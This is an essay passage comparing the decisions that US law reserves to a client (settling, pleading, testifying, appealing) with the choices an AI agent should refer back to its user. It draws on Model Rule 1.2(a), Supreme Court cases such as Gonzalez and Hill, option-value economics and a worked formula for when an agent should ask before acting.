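# Which AI agent decisions resemble settlement, plea and testimony choices

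## Which decisions does a lawyer have to leave to the client?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act in the world, for instance by sending messages, buying goods or signing up for services. People tend to give agents a goal and leave the steps open. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight home, and to move a dental appointment if the two clash, has not chosen the airline, the fare or the new appointment time. They may care a great deal about one of these choices and not at all about the others. Broader tasks leave more choices open. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, and asks in what circumstances and how often the agent should come back for the user's consent.

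In American law, a lawyer runs most of a case without asking the client to approve each step, but must leave a few decisions to the client, including whether to settle, how to plead to a criminal charge and whether to testify. Courts and bar associations have written down much of this division. The list of client decisions is of little direct use to an AI agent negotiating a phone contract, but if those decisions have something in common, the agent's designers could look for the same feature in choices that no court has considered.

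### Principals, agents, objectives and means

The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is the principal, so a lawyer's principal is the client. DeMott and Tan (2025) define agency in law as a relationship of consent in which one person agrees that another will have power to affect the first person's legal relations, and keeps a right to control how the other uses that power. When a lawyer agrees to something within that power, the client has agreed to it, so the limits of the power matter a great deal to the client.

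For agents in general, the standard test of authority is in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reprints the test. An agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes the agent to do it. The test has no fixed list of forbidden choices, so a restaurant buyer who knows the chef's taste very well may decide nearly everything.

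Lawyers work under stricter rules, because some choices belong to the client even when the lawyer could predict what the client would choose. A reserved decision is one that the agent must leave to the principal, however skilled the agent is.

Lawyers distinguish objectives, which are what the client wants from the case, from means, which are the methods of getting it. The client decides the objectives, and the lawyer largely manages the means. In the flight example, getting home in time is the objective and the choice of airline is a means. Some choices are harder to classify. A traveller who dreads night flights may well regard the departure time as part of what she asked for, while another traveller would never think to mention it.

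### Model Rule 1.2(a), sentence by sentence

The usual starting point is Rule 1.2(a) of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of lawyers, writes the Model Rules, which bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. The ABA's wording appears in its *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021). Minnesota adopted that wording almost unchanged, and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* gives the text with the official comments.

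A lawyer must abide by the client's decisions on the objectives of the representation and must consult the client on the means. The lawyer has to discuss the methods with the client but does not need approval for each one. The client's authority has two limits. Lawyer and client may agree to narrow the work if the narrowing is reasonable and the client gives informed consent, and a lawyer may not help with conduct that the lawyer knows to be criminal or fraudulent.

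Under the second sentence, a lawyer may take any action the engagement impliedly authorises, such as writing letters and filing papers, without asking the client's permission each time.

The third sentence reads, "A lawyer shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter." To settle is to end a dispute on terms that both sides accept. The lawyer must follow the client's decision to accept or refuse an offer, even if the lawyer thinks that decision is a mistake.

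The fourth sentence applies only to criminal cases. After consulting the lawyer, the client decides what plea to enter, whether to give up trial by jury, and whether to testify. The lawyer then follows those decisions.

The drafters gave no reason in the four sentences for picking these decisions. In the first comment they wrote that the client has ultimate authority over the purposes of the representation, and that the specified decisions, such as settlement, "must also be made by the client". The word "also" can be read in two ways. Settlement and the rest might be examples of objectives, spelled out to avoid doubt, or they might be means that the drafters took away from the lawyer for some other reason. If they are examples of objectives, the rule already contains the principle behind the list. Otherwise, that principle still has to be found.

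The other comments cover decisions that fall between the client's and the lawyer's. Clients normally defer to the lawyer on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to the client on how much to spend and on concern for other people the case might hurt. The comments do not prescribe who wins a disagreement about means. The lawyer and client should look for a solution they can both accept, and if they can't find one, the lawyer may withdraw or the client may dismiss the lawyer. So the client's influence extends well beyond the named decisions, but there it depends more on custom and on the power to end the relationship.

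A client may also authorise a specific action at the outset, and the lawyer may then take it without asking again unless circumstances change materially. The client can withdraw this authorisation at any time.

The rule's wording varies by state. New Hampshire deleted the last two sentences, on settlement and on the criminal decisions, according to the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*. The deletion doesn't by itself give those choices to lawyers, since clients there still have other law to rely on. The rule also omits a decision that the Supreme Court counts as the client's, which is whether to appeal, or ask a higher court to review the conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Barnes* (1983) lists that decision alongside those about the plea, the jury and testimony. The Court's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018)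 lists the same four, but describes the last as the choice to forgo an appeal.

### Ten test decisions

Together, the rule and the U.S. Supreme Court's list reserve five decisions for the client: settling, pleading, waiving a jury, testifying and appealing. Supreme Court cases also give five examples of what courts call tactical decisions, which a lawyer may make without the client's personal consent. *Jones v. Barnes* left the choice of arguments on appeal to the lawyer. *New York v. Hill* (2000) covers the trial date and objections to evidence, and *Gonzalez v. United States* (2008) covers the choice of witnesses and whether to accept a magistrate judge.

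The table pairs each decision reserved for the client with a tactical one on a related subject. The pairing is only for convenience, and courts do not use it.

| Subject | The client decides | The lawyer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the other side | Settling: ending a civil dispute on agreed terms, without a judgment | Agreeing a trial date: accepting a day for the trial, even one past a legal deadline |
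| Contesting the charge | Pleading: answering a criminal charge with guilty or not guilty | Objecting to evidence: asking the judge to keep a document or an answer from the jury |
| The jury | Waiving a jury: letting a judge alone decide on guilt | Accepting a magistrate judge for jury selection: letting a federal judge without life tenure preside while the parties pick jurors |
| Who gives evidence | Testifying: taking the stand in one's own defence and facing the prosecutor's questions, or declining to | Choosing witnesses: deciding which other people to call |
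| Review by a higher court | Appealing: asking for a review of the conviction, or letting it stand | Choosing arguments on appeal: picking the errors to raise |

The subject of a decision doesn't determine who makes it, because each row contains two decisions on the same subject, one made by the client and the other by the lawyer. The client decides whether to have a jury, while the lawyer decides whether to accept a magistrate judge for jury selection. The client decides whether to appeal, and the lawyer decides which issues to raise. Any explanation has to account for why decisions in the same row belong to different people.

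The decisions in the right-hand column can also be serious. In *Taylor v. Illinois* (1988), a defence lawyer failed to name a witness when the rules required it. The trial judge penalised this by barring the witness from testifying, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the penalty. The justices reasoned that the lawyer necessarily has full authority to manage the trial and that the client must accept the consequences of the lawyer's decisions. A defendant whose case rests on one witness could lose their whole defence this way.

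The tactical decisions also differ in what happens when a client objects. In *Jones v. Barnes* the client had asked for particular arguments, and his lawyer was free to leave some of them out. In *Gonzalez* nobody had asked the client anything, and the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open what would follow if a client objected in time to his lawyer's consent. In all five tactical decisions, the lawyer may at least go ahead when the client has said nothing. For the five reserved decisions, the client's silence is not enough under the rule and the Court's list. The comparison with AI agents depends on whether silence is enough, because users say nothing about most of the choices that come up during a task.

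### Four candidate principles

Lawyers, judges and common sense suggest four features that might explain the left-hand column.

A decision that a lawyer has to leave to the client may have high stakes, since a guilty plea, for example, can lead to years in prison. It may be impossible to undo. It may involve a waiver, which means knowingly giving up a legal right, in person or through someone authorised to do so; a defendant who pleads guilty gives up the right to a trial. Or it may depend on the client's aims, so two sensible clients with the same evidence and advice could choose differently because they want different things.

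All four principles sound plausible for the guilty plea, which is grave, hard to reverse, a surrender of rights and a matter of what the defendant can live with. That example alone therefore can't distinguish them. A principle should include the five decisions on the left and exclude the five on the right. If it misses a reserved decision, an AI agent built on it would go ahead where it should have asked the user. If it includes tactical decisions, the agent would keep interrupting, and the user would lose much of the benefit of delegating the task.

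There may be no principle that explains which decisions belong to the client. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the outcome in *Gonzalez* but not with the reasoning, knew of no way to identify the rights that a defendant must waive in person "except by sheer prescription", and would have left the matter to statutes and rules of procedure. He was disputing the claim that the Constitution itself draws the line. But if he was right about the list as a whole, it reflects choices that lawmakers happened to make, and a designer of AI agents could not generalise from it.

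### Why the comparison is one of function

A lawyer is an agent in the full legal sense, but the scholars here agree that an AI agent is not. The Restatement, as quoted by Kolt, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues conclude that AI agents are not legal agents in most current settings, and give three reasons. First, agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the companies that train, host and adapt a model all shape what an AI agent does for its user. Second, the systems cannot fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Third, the threat of liability deters human agents from misconduct but cannot deter something without assets, reputation or freedom to lose. An earlier draft of the argument, *Agents Aren't Agents*,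 rests on the simpler point that AI systems are not legal actors and cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence.

An AI agent's work can still be compared with a lawyer's. As Cheong and colleagues themselves describe it, a person who hands a task to an agent specifies the ends, and the system chooses the means. The agent then sends messages, places bookings and makes commitments that other people rely on, and the user has to deal with the results, much as a lawyer's client does. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose using legal concepts as a blueprint for designing AI systems, and are explicit that this does not require treating the systems as legal persons. The question of which choices should go back to the person who set the task carries over to the design of agents, but the lawyer's duties and liabilities do not.

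Several parties steer an AI agent, and Cheong and colleagues regard it as indeterminate which of them the legal term "principal" would fit. Here it means the person or organisation for whom the agent carries out the task, usually the user. This definition doesn't determine who would be legally responsible for a bad purchase.

The difference in status between lawyers and AI agents affects how far one can reason from one to the other. Lawyers have their freedom partly because of their expertise. In *Gonzalez* the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a lawyer will in most instances understand procedural choices better than the client does. Lawyers can also lose their licences. If the law withholds a decision even from a trained professional with that much to lose, there is a fair case for withholding its counterpart from an AI agent. The reverse inference is much weaker. A lawyer's authority to pick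 the witnesses does not show that an AI agent should pick them, because the agent's competence at that task would still need to be shown.

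## Are they reserved because they are grave or final?

The simplest explanation for the list is that the client has to live with the result. The client, not the lawyer, goes to prison or loses money when a case goes badly. In *Fear of Adversariness*, Metzger (2013) objects to a complaint in the ABA's standards for criminal lawyers about clients who pluck at the lawyer's sleeve during a trial. She finds it patronising because only the defendant risks prison, or even death.

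### The size of the stakes

Metzger gives lawyers a good reason to listen, but her point does not explain why five decisions belong to the client and five to the lawyer, because the client bears the consequences of all ten. If stakes explain the division, it must be because grave decisions go to the client and lesser ones to the lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes written as if this were so. In *Gonzalez* it described the plea, the jury, testimony and appeal as choices "so important that an attorney must seek the client's consent".

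The choice of witnesses is hard to fit into this account. In *Taylor v. Illinois*, the case of the barred witness, a jury convicted Taylor of the attempted murder of Jack Bridges in a Chicago street fight. Prosecution witnesses said that Taylor shot Bridges in the back. Two sisters who were friends of Taylor's testified that Bridges's brother had the gun and shot Bridges by mistake.

On the second day of the trial, Taylor's lawyer asked to add a witness, Alfred Wormley, and claimed he had been unable to find Wormley earlier. With the jury out of the room, Wormley testified that before the fight he had seen Bridges and his brother with two guns wrapped in a blanket, and had warned Taylor. He also revealed that the lawyer had visited him at home the week before. The judge decided that the lawyer had broken the disclosure rules on purpose, doubted Wormley's story, and did not let him testify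 before the jury.

Taylor argued that he should not suffer for his lawyer's misconduct, and lost by five votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court. The majority thought that trials could not work if clients had to approve every tactical decision. It also thought it impracticable for judges to investigate whether the lawyer or the client was to blame, partly because the law protects what the two say to each other. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, saw no evidence that Taylor had played any part in hiding the witness, and wrote that an innocent man might be serving ten years because of a five-day delay. But he conceded that holding clients to their lawyers' ordinary tactical errors was arguably the only way to stop lawyers' second thoughts from disrupting trials.

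*Taylor* is an unusual example of choosing a witness because the lawyer broke a rule. A Florida murder case is a clearer example. Vincent Puglisi, charged with first-degree murder, wanted to call a co-defendant to testify, but his lawyers thought this would hurt him. According to the ABA Journal, the bar association's magazine, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the lawyer has the final word on witnesses for as long as he or she represents the client. The decision belonged to the lawyer even though the charge was grave and the client had made his wishes plain. The same court had taken roughly the opposite view in 1984, so who should decide was open to argument for a long time.

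Clients keep some decisions even when little is at stake. Rule 1.2(a) has no minimum sum, so a lawyer needs the client's decision to settle a $300 claim just as for a $3 million one. Federal law on magistrate judges also doesn't follow the gravity of the charge. A magistrate judge may try a misdemeanor only if the defendant personally consents, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a lawyer's consent to have one conduct jury selection in a felony trial. Gonzalez, the defendant in that case, pointed to this mismatch, and the justices answered that Congress need not have thought the two situations called for the same form of consent. The misdemeanor defendant also gives up a district judge for the whole trial and the sentence, while Gonzalez gave one up only for jury selection.

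A defender of the stakes principle could reply that lawmakers think about typical cases. Most settlements matter to the client, and a rule without a threshold is easier to follow than one that makes lawyers guess which sums are large. This would explain why settling a $300 claim is reserved to the client, but not why choosing witnesses isn't. The choice of witnesses is typically important too, and the majority in *Taylor* wrote that few rights are more fundamental than the defendant's right to present them.

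So something besides the stakes must explain why some decisions stay with the lawyer. The judges themselves point to the burden of consulting the client. In *Gonzalez* they worried that long explanations would distract the lawyer from more pressing work and that the client might not understand them. Chief Justice Warren Burger went further in a 1977 opinion. Lawyers must decide on the spot whether testimony is hearsay, meaning a report of what somebody said outside court, and a defendant can rarely judge that. Burger thought the interruptions would make trials unworkable if clients had to approve each such decision.

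This is convincing for objections during testimony, but less so for the other tactical decisions. Gonzalez was present when the magistrate judge asked his lawyer for consent, so somebody could have asked him, and a lawyer usually has weeks to discuss the witnesses with the client. Metzger suspects that the U.S. Supreme Court moved control to lawyers to keep cases moving, because it feared how many trial procedures defendants would demand if they were in charge. If she is right, some decisions went to lawyers for the courts' convenience, and an AI agent's designer would have no reason to copy that part of the list.

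### Decisions that nobody can take back

A decision is final if the person who made it cannot reasonably return to their earlier position. Some approval rules for AI agents already use a similar test, and it fits several of the client's decisions. A settlement ends the dispute, and a defendant who testifies cannot make the jury forget the answers. Metzger quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's description of plea bargains as leading to a "largely final disposition" of most criminal cases. When she wrote, guilty pleas accounted for nearly 95% of criminal convictions.

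A lawyer's decisions can be just as final. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wainwright v. Sykes* (1977) concerned an objection that the defence did not make. Sykes told the police that he had shot a man, and a Florida jury convicted him of third-degree murder after hearing about the statement. He later argued that he had not understood the warnings the police read him beforehand about his rights, and there was evidence that he had been drinking. But Florida generally required defendants to challenge a confession before trial, and his lawyer had never objected on this ground.

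After losing in the state courts, Sykes turned to habeas corpus, a procedure in which federal judges decide whether a state is holding a prisoner in violation of the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges could not consider his claim unless he showed "cause" for the missing objection and actual "prejudice" from it. The Court left both terms largely undefined, but it found neither in his case because he had not explained the missing objection and the other evidence against him was strong.

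The justices gave several reasons for being strict. An objection at trial lets the judge look into a confession while the witnesses' memories are fresh. It may also keep the evidence out, so that the jury acquits and there is nothing left to dispute. The majority also feared "sandbagging", in which a defence lawyer holds back a claim and raises it only if the jury convicts.

Sykes probably lost little. He had told the police at the scene that he shot Gilbert, and Justice John Paul Stevens thought a competent lawyer might have wanted the jury to hear the later statement because it portrayed the shooting as a response to provocation. But the rule applies far beyond his case. The book chapter *Procedural Default* describes a later decision, *Coleman*, that barred federal review whenever a prisoner had lost a claim by breaking an independent and adequate state procedural rule, unless the prisoner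 could show cause and prejudice or a fundamental miscarriage of justice.

*Fay v. Noia* (1963), which the justices discussed at length in *Sykes*, helps to separate finality from the question of who decides. Noia, a New York prisoner serving a life sentence, had not appealed against a conviction that rested on a coerced confession. A successful appeal could have led to a new trial and a death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court let him raise the claim years later, because he would lose it only if he had knowingly given it up himself. Burger wanted to keep that standard for Noia and refuse it to Sykes. He reasoned that whether to appeal was Noia's own decision, so judges should ask what Noia had chosen. Objections belong to the lawyer, so Sykes's own choice did not matter. Both men stood to lose a constitutional claim for good, so finality can't have been how Burger determined which decision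 belonged to the client.

Finality also explains the client's authority less well than it seems to, because the client makes even the choices that can often be changed later. Accepting a settlement is final, but a client who refuses one may well get another offer. A guilty plea is hard to withdraw, but a defendant who pleads not guilty can usually plead guilty later. If finality were the reason for the rule, a lawyer could turn down offers and plead not guilty without asking, but the law leaves those choices to the client too.

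The table applies the two tests to all ten decisions. No court has rated them this way, and some entries are debatable.

| Decision | Who decides | Can it determine the outcome? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Client | Yes, though the sum may be tiny | Accepting: rarely. Refusing: often |
| Pleading | Client | Yes, if the plea is guilty | Guilty: with difficulty. Not guilty: usually |
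| Waiving a jury | Client | Sometimes | Not easily once the trial is under way |
| Testifying | Client | Sometimes | Not once the jury has heard the answers |
| Appealing | Client | Yes, if the appeal would succeed | Not easily after the deadline |
| Agreeing a trial date | Lawyer | Sometimes | Not once the earlier deadline has passed |
| Objecting to evidence | Lawyer | Yes, if the evidence is a confession | Rarely, after *Sykes* |
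| Accepting a magistrate judge for jury selection | Lawyer | Seldom | Often, since a district judge can still rule on objections |
| Choosing witnesses | Lawyer | Yes | Not easily after the evidence closes |
| Choosing arguments on appeal | Lawyer | Yes, if the lawyer drops the winning one | Rarely |

Consent to a magistrate judge is the only entry that directly supports the finality principle. The U.S. Supreme Court let Gonzalez's lawyer consent for him partly because a district judge could have corrected the magistrate judge's rulings without delaying the trial. The justices distinguished this from a case where a magistrate judge takes over after the trial has begun, when a correction might be disruptive.

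How final a decision is also depends on what courts are willing to reopen. In *Sykes*, the Supreme Court made a lawyer's failure to object harder to undo. In *McCoy*, it treated a lawyer's overriding of his client as a structural error, which is an error so basic that a new trial follows without proof that it changed the result. Explaining the client's list of decisions by their finality is therefore partly circular, because judges have made some mistakes easier to reverse on the ground that the decision was the client's.

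### The value of keeping an option open

Even if finality does not distinguish the client's decisions from others, it is a good reason for caution, and economists have explained why. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts from the observation that in most business investment, a firm cannot get its money back but can usually delay spending it until it knows more about prices and costs. An earlier paper, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), derived a formula for the best time to start such a project and found that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" does not properly account for the value of waiting. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, built a general account of firms' investment decisions on the same idea. What a person gains by being able to choose later, with more information, is called option value.

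Waiting is valuable when a decision is both final and uncertain in its outcome. Suppose a firm can build a factory for $100 million and will learn next year whether the factory is worth $150 million or $60 million, which are equally likely. Building now brings an average gain of $5 million. If the firm waits, it will build only in the good case, gaining $50 million half the time, or $25 million on average, ignoring the cost of the delay. It should wait, even though the factory looks profitable today. If the firm could sell the factory back for what it paid, building now would also be worth $25 million, so waiting would gain nothing. Waiting would also gain nothing if the firm already knew the factory's value.

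Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies this theory to tasks that people do entirely on computers but that AI does unreliably. Committing to an irreversible action gives up the option to do something else, so Li argues that an agent should require more than a favourable average outcome before it commits. Li also claims that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they treat each decision as a single calculation. This criticism is fair for a system that compares only acting with doing nothing. But the factory example is itself an expected-value calculation, and it gives the right answer because it includes waiting as a choice.

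The information that a lawyer or an AI agent lacks is often something the principal already knows, so they can ask, whereas the firm has to wait for the market.

### When should an agent ask?

The next example is also an illustration, with invented numbers. An AI agent has found a deal for its principal and must decide whether to accept it at once or ask her first. Four quantities matter:

- q is the chance that she would refuse the deal.
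- G is her gain if it is a deal she would accept.
- L is her loss if the agent accepts a deal she would have refused.
- d is the chance that the offer lapses while the agent asks.

If the agent accepts at once, the principal gains G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so accepting is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average.

If the agent asks, she can turn down a deal she doesn't want, so L no longer matters. But she gains G only if she wants the deal and it is still available. Asking is worth (1 − d)(1 − q)G.

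Subtracting one from the other shows that the agent should ask when

qL > d(1 − q)G.

The left side is the average loss from accepting deals she would have refused. The right side is the average gain she misses when good offers lapse.

Suppose q is 0.2, G is $1,000, L is $8,000 and d is 0.1. Acting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $8,000, or −$800. Asking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $720, so the agent should ask. If she can cancel the deal for $100, L falls to $100 and acting is worth $780. Asking is still worth $720, so the agent should act.

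The cost of getting out, L, affects the choice only after it is multiplied by q, the doubt about what the principal wants. Finality seems to explain the whole difference so far because only L has changed. The next table also varies q, and keeps G at $1,000 and d at 0.1.

| Deal | Chance she would refuse | Loss if she would | Acting is worth | Asking is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
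| Final, real doubt | 20% | $8,000 | −$800 | $720 | Ask |
| Cancellable, same doubt | 20% | $100 | $780 | $720 | Act |
| Final, very little doubt | 1% | $8,000 | $910 | $891 | Act |
| Cancellable, more doubt | 60% | $100 | $340 | $360 | Ask |

In the third row, the agent does slightly better by accepting an irreversible deal with $8,000 at risk than by asking, because the agent is nearly certain that the principal wants the deal. In the last row, it should ask about a deal that she could cancel cheaply, because she probably doesn't want it. If either q or L is zero, asking gains her nothing.

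The better choice changes at q = dG / (dG + L). For the final deal this is about 1.2%, so the agent should ask unless it is very sure of her answer. For the cancellable deal it is 50%. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proves more generally that when the value of each choice changes linearly with some probability, the best choice changes only at fixed switching points and moves in one direction as the probability rises.

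The condition doesn't depend on the size of the deal. If G is $1 and L is $8, with q and d unchanged, the agent should still ask, because both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor. This may be part of why a lawyer has to ask about a $300 settlement. The result assumes that asking places no burden on the principal. In practice, every question takes some of her time, however small the deal, so the stakes still matter as a reason not to ask about trivial deals.

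*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), on AI systems that operate computers and robots, similarly notes that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can reverse it, but that the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how language models deal with unclear preferences, gives the example of an apartment search in which the agent doesn't know how the user ranks two preferences. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the agent has no reason to ask. So q is only the chance that the principal's answer would change the decision, and it can be close to zero even when the agent knows little about the principal's tastes. If no apartment fits the user's budget and commute, learning more about preferences doesn't help, and the agent should instead propose relaxing one of the limits.

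### Where the calculation and the law part

The calculation explains why some decisions belong to the lawyer. During testimony, the chance to object passes in seconds, so d is close to 1 and asking the client is worth almost nothing. The calculation also helps explain many decisions that aren't urgent, because q is small if the client only wants to win and has no independent view of how to do it.

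Puglisi is a harder case for the formula. His lawyers had time to ask him and already knew that he disagreed with them, so asking would not have resolved any doubt. The formula counts a deal the principal would refuse as a loss to her. The Florida judges did not treat Puglisi's wishes that way, because he and his lawyers disagreed about which witness would help his defence, and the judges trusted the lawyers on that. A refusal can reveal what a person wants or only what they predict will work, and q does not distinguish between the two.

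The law also departs from the formula when q is tiny, because the client decides whether to settle even if the lawyer can predict the answer. One reason for such a rule is that q is the lawyer's own estimate, and nobody checks it before the case is over.

AI agents have the same weakness. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several weighted guesses about what the user intends. It estimates the chance that the user will correct it as one minus the weight of its most likely guess, so if it puts 80% on that guess, it expects a correction 20% of the time. If the agent is confidently wrong, it will set that chance near zero and go ahead, and when the deal is final, the user finds out too late to correct it.

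## Are they reserved because they give up a legal right?

A lawyer must ask a client before accepting a settlement, even when almost certain the client will agree. One explanation is that some choices give up a legal right, which only the holder of that right can do. Hamilton (2022), in *The Right to Decide an Attorney Is Wrong*, applies this explanation to pleading guilty, waiving a jury, testifying and appealing. She argues that each decision requires the defendant to waive a constitutional right, so the defendant must have all the power to decide.

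### What it takes to waive a right

The usual definition of waiver comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938). Two Marines, Johnson and Bridwell, were jailed in Charleston on charges of passing counterfeit money. They had a lawyer at a preliminary hearing but couldn't afford one for the trial. On January 23, 1935, they learned of the formal charges, pleaded not guilty, told the judge that they had no lawyer but were ready, and were tried and sentenced to four and a half years. Bridwell objected to one witness's entire testimony on the ground that it was false. The men had five days to appeal but did not apply until May.

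Johnson later argued that he had not known of his right to a lawyer. The justices defined a waiver as ordinarily "an intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right or privilege". They said judges should presume that a defendant has not waived a right, and should consider his background, experience and conduct when deciding whether he has. They sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Johnson had waived his right.

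This definition covers a person who waives their own right. It leaves open whether someone else can waive it for them, and Johnson's case could not settle that question because he had no lawyer at his trial.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brookhart v. Janis* (1966), the defendant did have a lawyer. James Brookhart was charged with forgery in Ohio, pleaded not guilty and signed papers giving up a jury. On the day of trial, his court-appointed lawyer told the judge that this was a "prima facie" case. Under this local practice, the prosecution presented only enough evidence to support a conviction, while the defence called no witnesses and did not question the prosecution's. The judge remarked that a defendant in such a case in effect admits his guilt. Brookhart interrupted to say that he was in no way pleading guilty. The judge told him to make up his mind, and the lawyer replied that a prima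 facie trial was all they wanted. The judge convicted Brookhart after hearing evidence that included an alleged confession by a co-defendant who never testified.

Ohio's lawyers argued that the practice helped people who could not win at trial but could face a penalty in a related civil suit if they pleaded guilty. A well-informed client might therefore have chosen it, but Brookhart had told the judge he was not pleading guilty. The justices reversed the decision against him and held that when a client says in open court that he wants to plead not guilty, his lawyer cannot override him by entering a different plea under another name.

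Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing separately, thought a lawyer could make tactical choices, such as whether to question a particular witness, even if the client explicitly disapproved. But he thought agreeing to the prima facie trial meant giving up so many of the rights that normally go with a trial that it was almost a guilty plea. Harlan was less sure than his colleagues of what Brookhart had understood, and wanted a hearing to find out.

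### The missed deadline in *Hill*

In *New York v. Hill*, a lawyer gave up the client's right to a trial within a set time, and the client lost. Hill was a prisoner in Ohio when New York charged him with murder and robbery. Under an agreement between states, a prisoner who asked for a trial had to get one within 180 days, not counting certain delays, or the charges would be permanently dismissed. When the lawyers met to set a date, 167 days had already counted towards the limit. The prosecutor suggested May 1, almost four months away, and Hill's lawyer answered, "That will be fine, Your Honor."

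In April, Hill asked the judge to dismiss the charges because the deadline had passed. The judge refused, and a jury convicted him. New York's highest court then sided with Hill, reasoning that his lawyer had only accepted the date, not asked for it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this distinction would let defendants accept a delay and later use it to escape trial.

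Nobody had shown that Hill himself agreed to the delay, so by the definition in *Johnson* he had waived nothing. Scalia answered that the requirements for a waiver depend on the right. The defendant must make an informed choice in person to waive "certain fundamental rights", such as the right to plead not guilty, but the lawyer's agreement is enough for others. Scalia put trial dates in the second group because only the lawyer can judge whether a delay helps the defence and whether the defence could be ready sooner. The agreement between the states also allowed a judge to postpone a trial with either the prisoner or his lawyer present.

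After *Hill*, the waiver principle meant that clients decided only when the right at stake was fundamental. The justices had not explained how to tell which rights are fundamental.

### *Gonzalez* and the two kinds of choice

Homero Gonzalez faced five federal drug charges in Texas. Before jury selection, a magistrate judge called the lawyers to the bench and asked if they consented to her presiding over it, and Gonzalez's lawyer said yes. The lawyer also confirmed that Gonzalez was present and needed an interpreter. Nobody asked Gonzalez whether he consented, and nothing in the record showed that he knew he could refuse. He first complained after the jury had found him guilty. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about such cases. One required the defendant's own explicit consent, while another required only that neither the defendant nor the lawyer object.

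The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that Gonzalez had not heard or understood the exchange, and still ruled against him. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for seven justices, kept the division from *Hill*. He cited the guilty plea as a decision that needs the defendant's own consent, because federal rules require the judge to address the defendant in person and go through the rights the defendant would give up. Other decisions depend on the lawyer's trial strategy and tactics in the moment.

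Kennedy classed the decision to let a magistrate judge run jury selection as tactical because judges do it differently. Some question potential jurors themselves and others leave it to the lawyers, and a judge's tone may be formal or relaxed. A lawyer can tell which approach will suit the defence.

The majority's other reasons were lawyers' expertise and the burden of explaining decisions to clients. These are good practical reasons to leave many decisions to lawyers, but they don't show which ones clients should keep. A guilty plea is also hard to explain to someone without legal training, but the rules require the judge to explain it.

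Gonzalez also pointed to an earlier ruling that it is a structural error to impose a magistrate judge on a defendant who objects. He argued that if violating this right is serious enough to require a new trial, only the defendant should be able to give it up. Kennedy disagreed because the magistrate judge's power depends on consent, and a lawyer can consent for the client. So on the majority's view, a lawyer can waive a right even if violating it would require a new trial.

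### Scalia's case against ranking rights

By the time of *Gonzalez*, Scalia had rejected the distinction he used in *Hill*. He agreed that Gonzalez's lawyer could consent, but he disagreed with the majority's test. He wrote that the justices had often said only the client can waive fundamental rights, but had never decided a case on that ground except in cases about the right to a lawyer. That right is unusual because a defendant without a lawyer has nobody else to waive it. *Brookhart*, which the justices often cited for the general rule, held only that a client's stated wish to go to trial prevails over the lawyer's opinion.

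Scalia first attacked the idea of a tactical right, arguing that waiving any right can be tactical, depending on the circumstances. Even a guilty plea is "highly tactical", because it usually means weighing the prosecutor's offer against the possible results of a trial.

Scalia then asked what makes a right fundamental. He reasoned that a constitutional guarantee is not enough, because a lawyer can waive the constitutional right to confront prosecution witnesses, which includes questioning them. He could not imagine what else would be needed, and he knew of "no objective criterion for ranking rights".

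Scalia's alternative was that, under the Constitution, a lawyer can waive any right that can be waived, except the right to a lawyer. Agency ordinarily works this way, and he cited an 1839 New York decision that a prisoner who silently accepts his lawyer's agreements is bound like any other principal. He acknowledged that lawmakers might well want to add exceptions, as they have for guilty pleas.

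Scalia was discussing clients who say nothing. If a client objects, he wrote, the objection revokes the lawyer's authority for that action. Taken literally, this would give clients who object more control than they have now, since *Jones v. Barnes* allowed a lawyer to drop arguments that the client had asked for. Scalia did not explain how his rule fits with that case.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, also found little guidance in the earlier cases. But if some rights do need the defendant's personal waiver, he saw no reason to leave out the right to a judge with life tenure, because the framers of the Constitution thought independent judges as necessary to a fair trial as juries. Kennedy and Thomas therefore started from the same list of fundamental rights but disagreed about whether Gonzalez's right belonged on it.

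### Possible replies to Scalia

The majority did not answer Scalia at length, but one reply available to it was that a decision can be partly tactical. A lawyer is better placed to estimate the chance of an acquittal, but legal skill doesn't tell anyone whether a certain five years in prison is better than an even chance of fifteen. This seems right to me as a description of plea bargaining, but it justifies the list of reserved decisions by what the client wants rather than by the waiver of a right.

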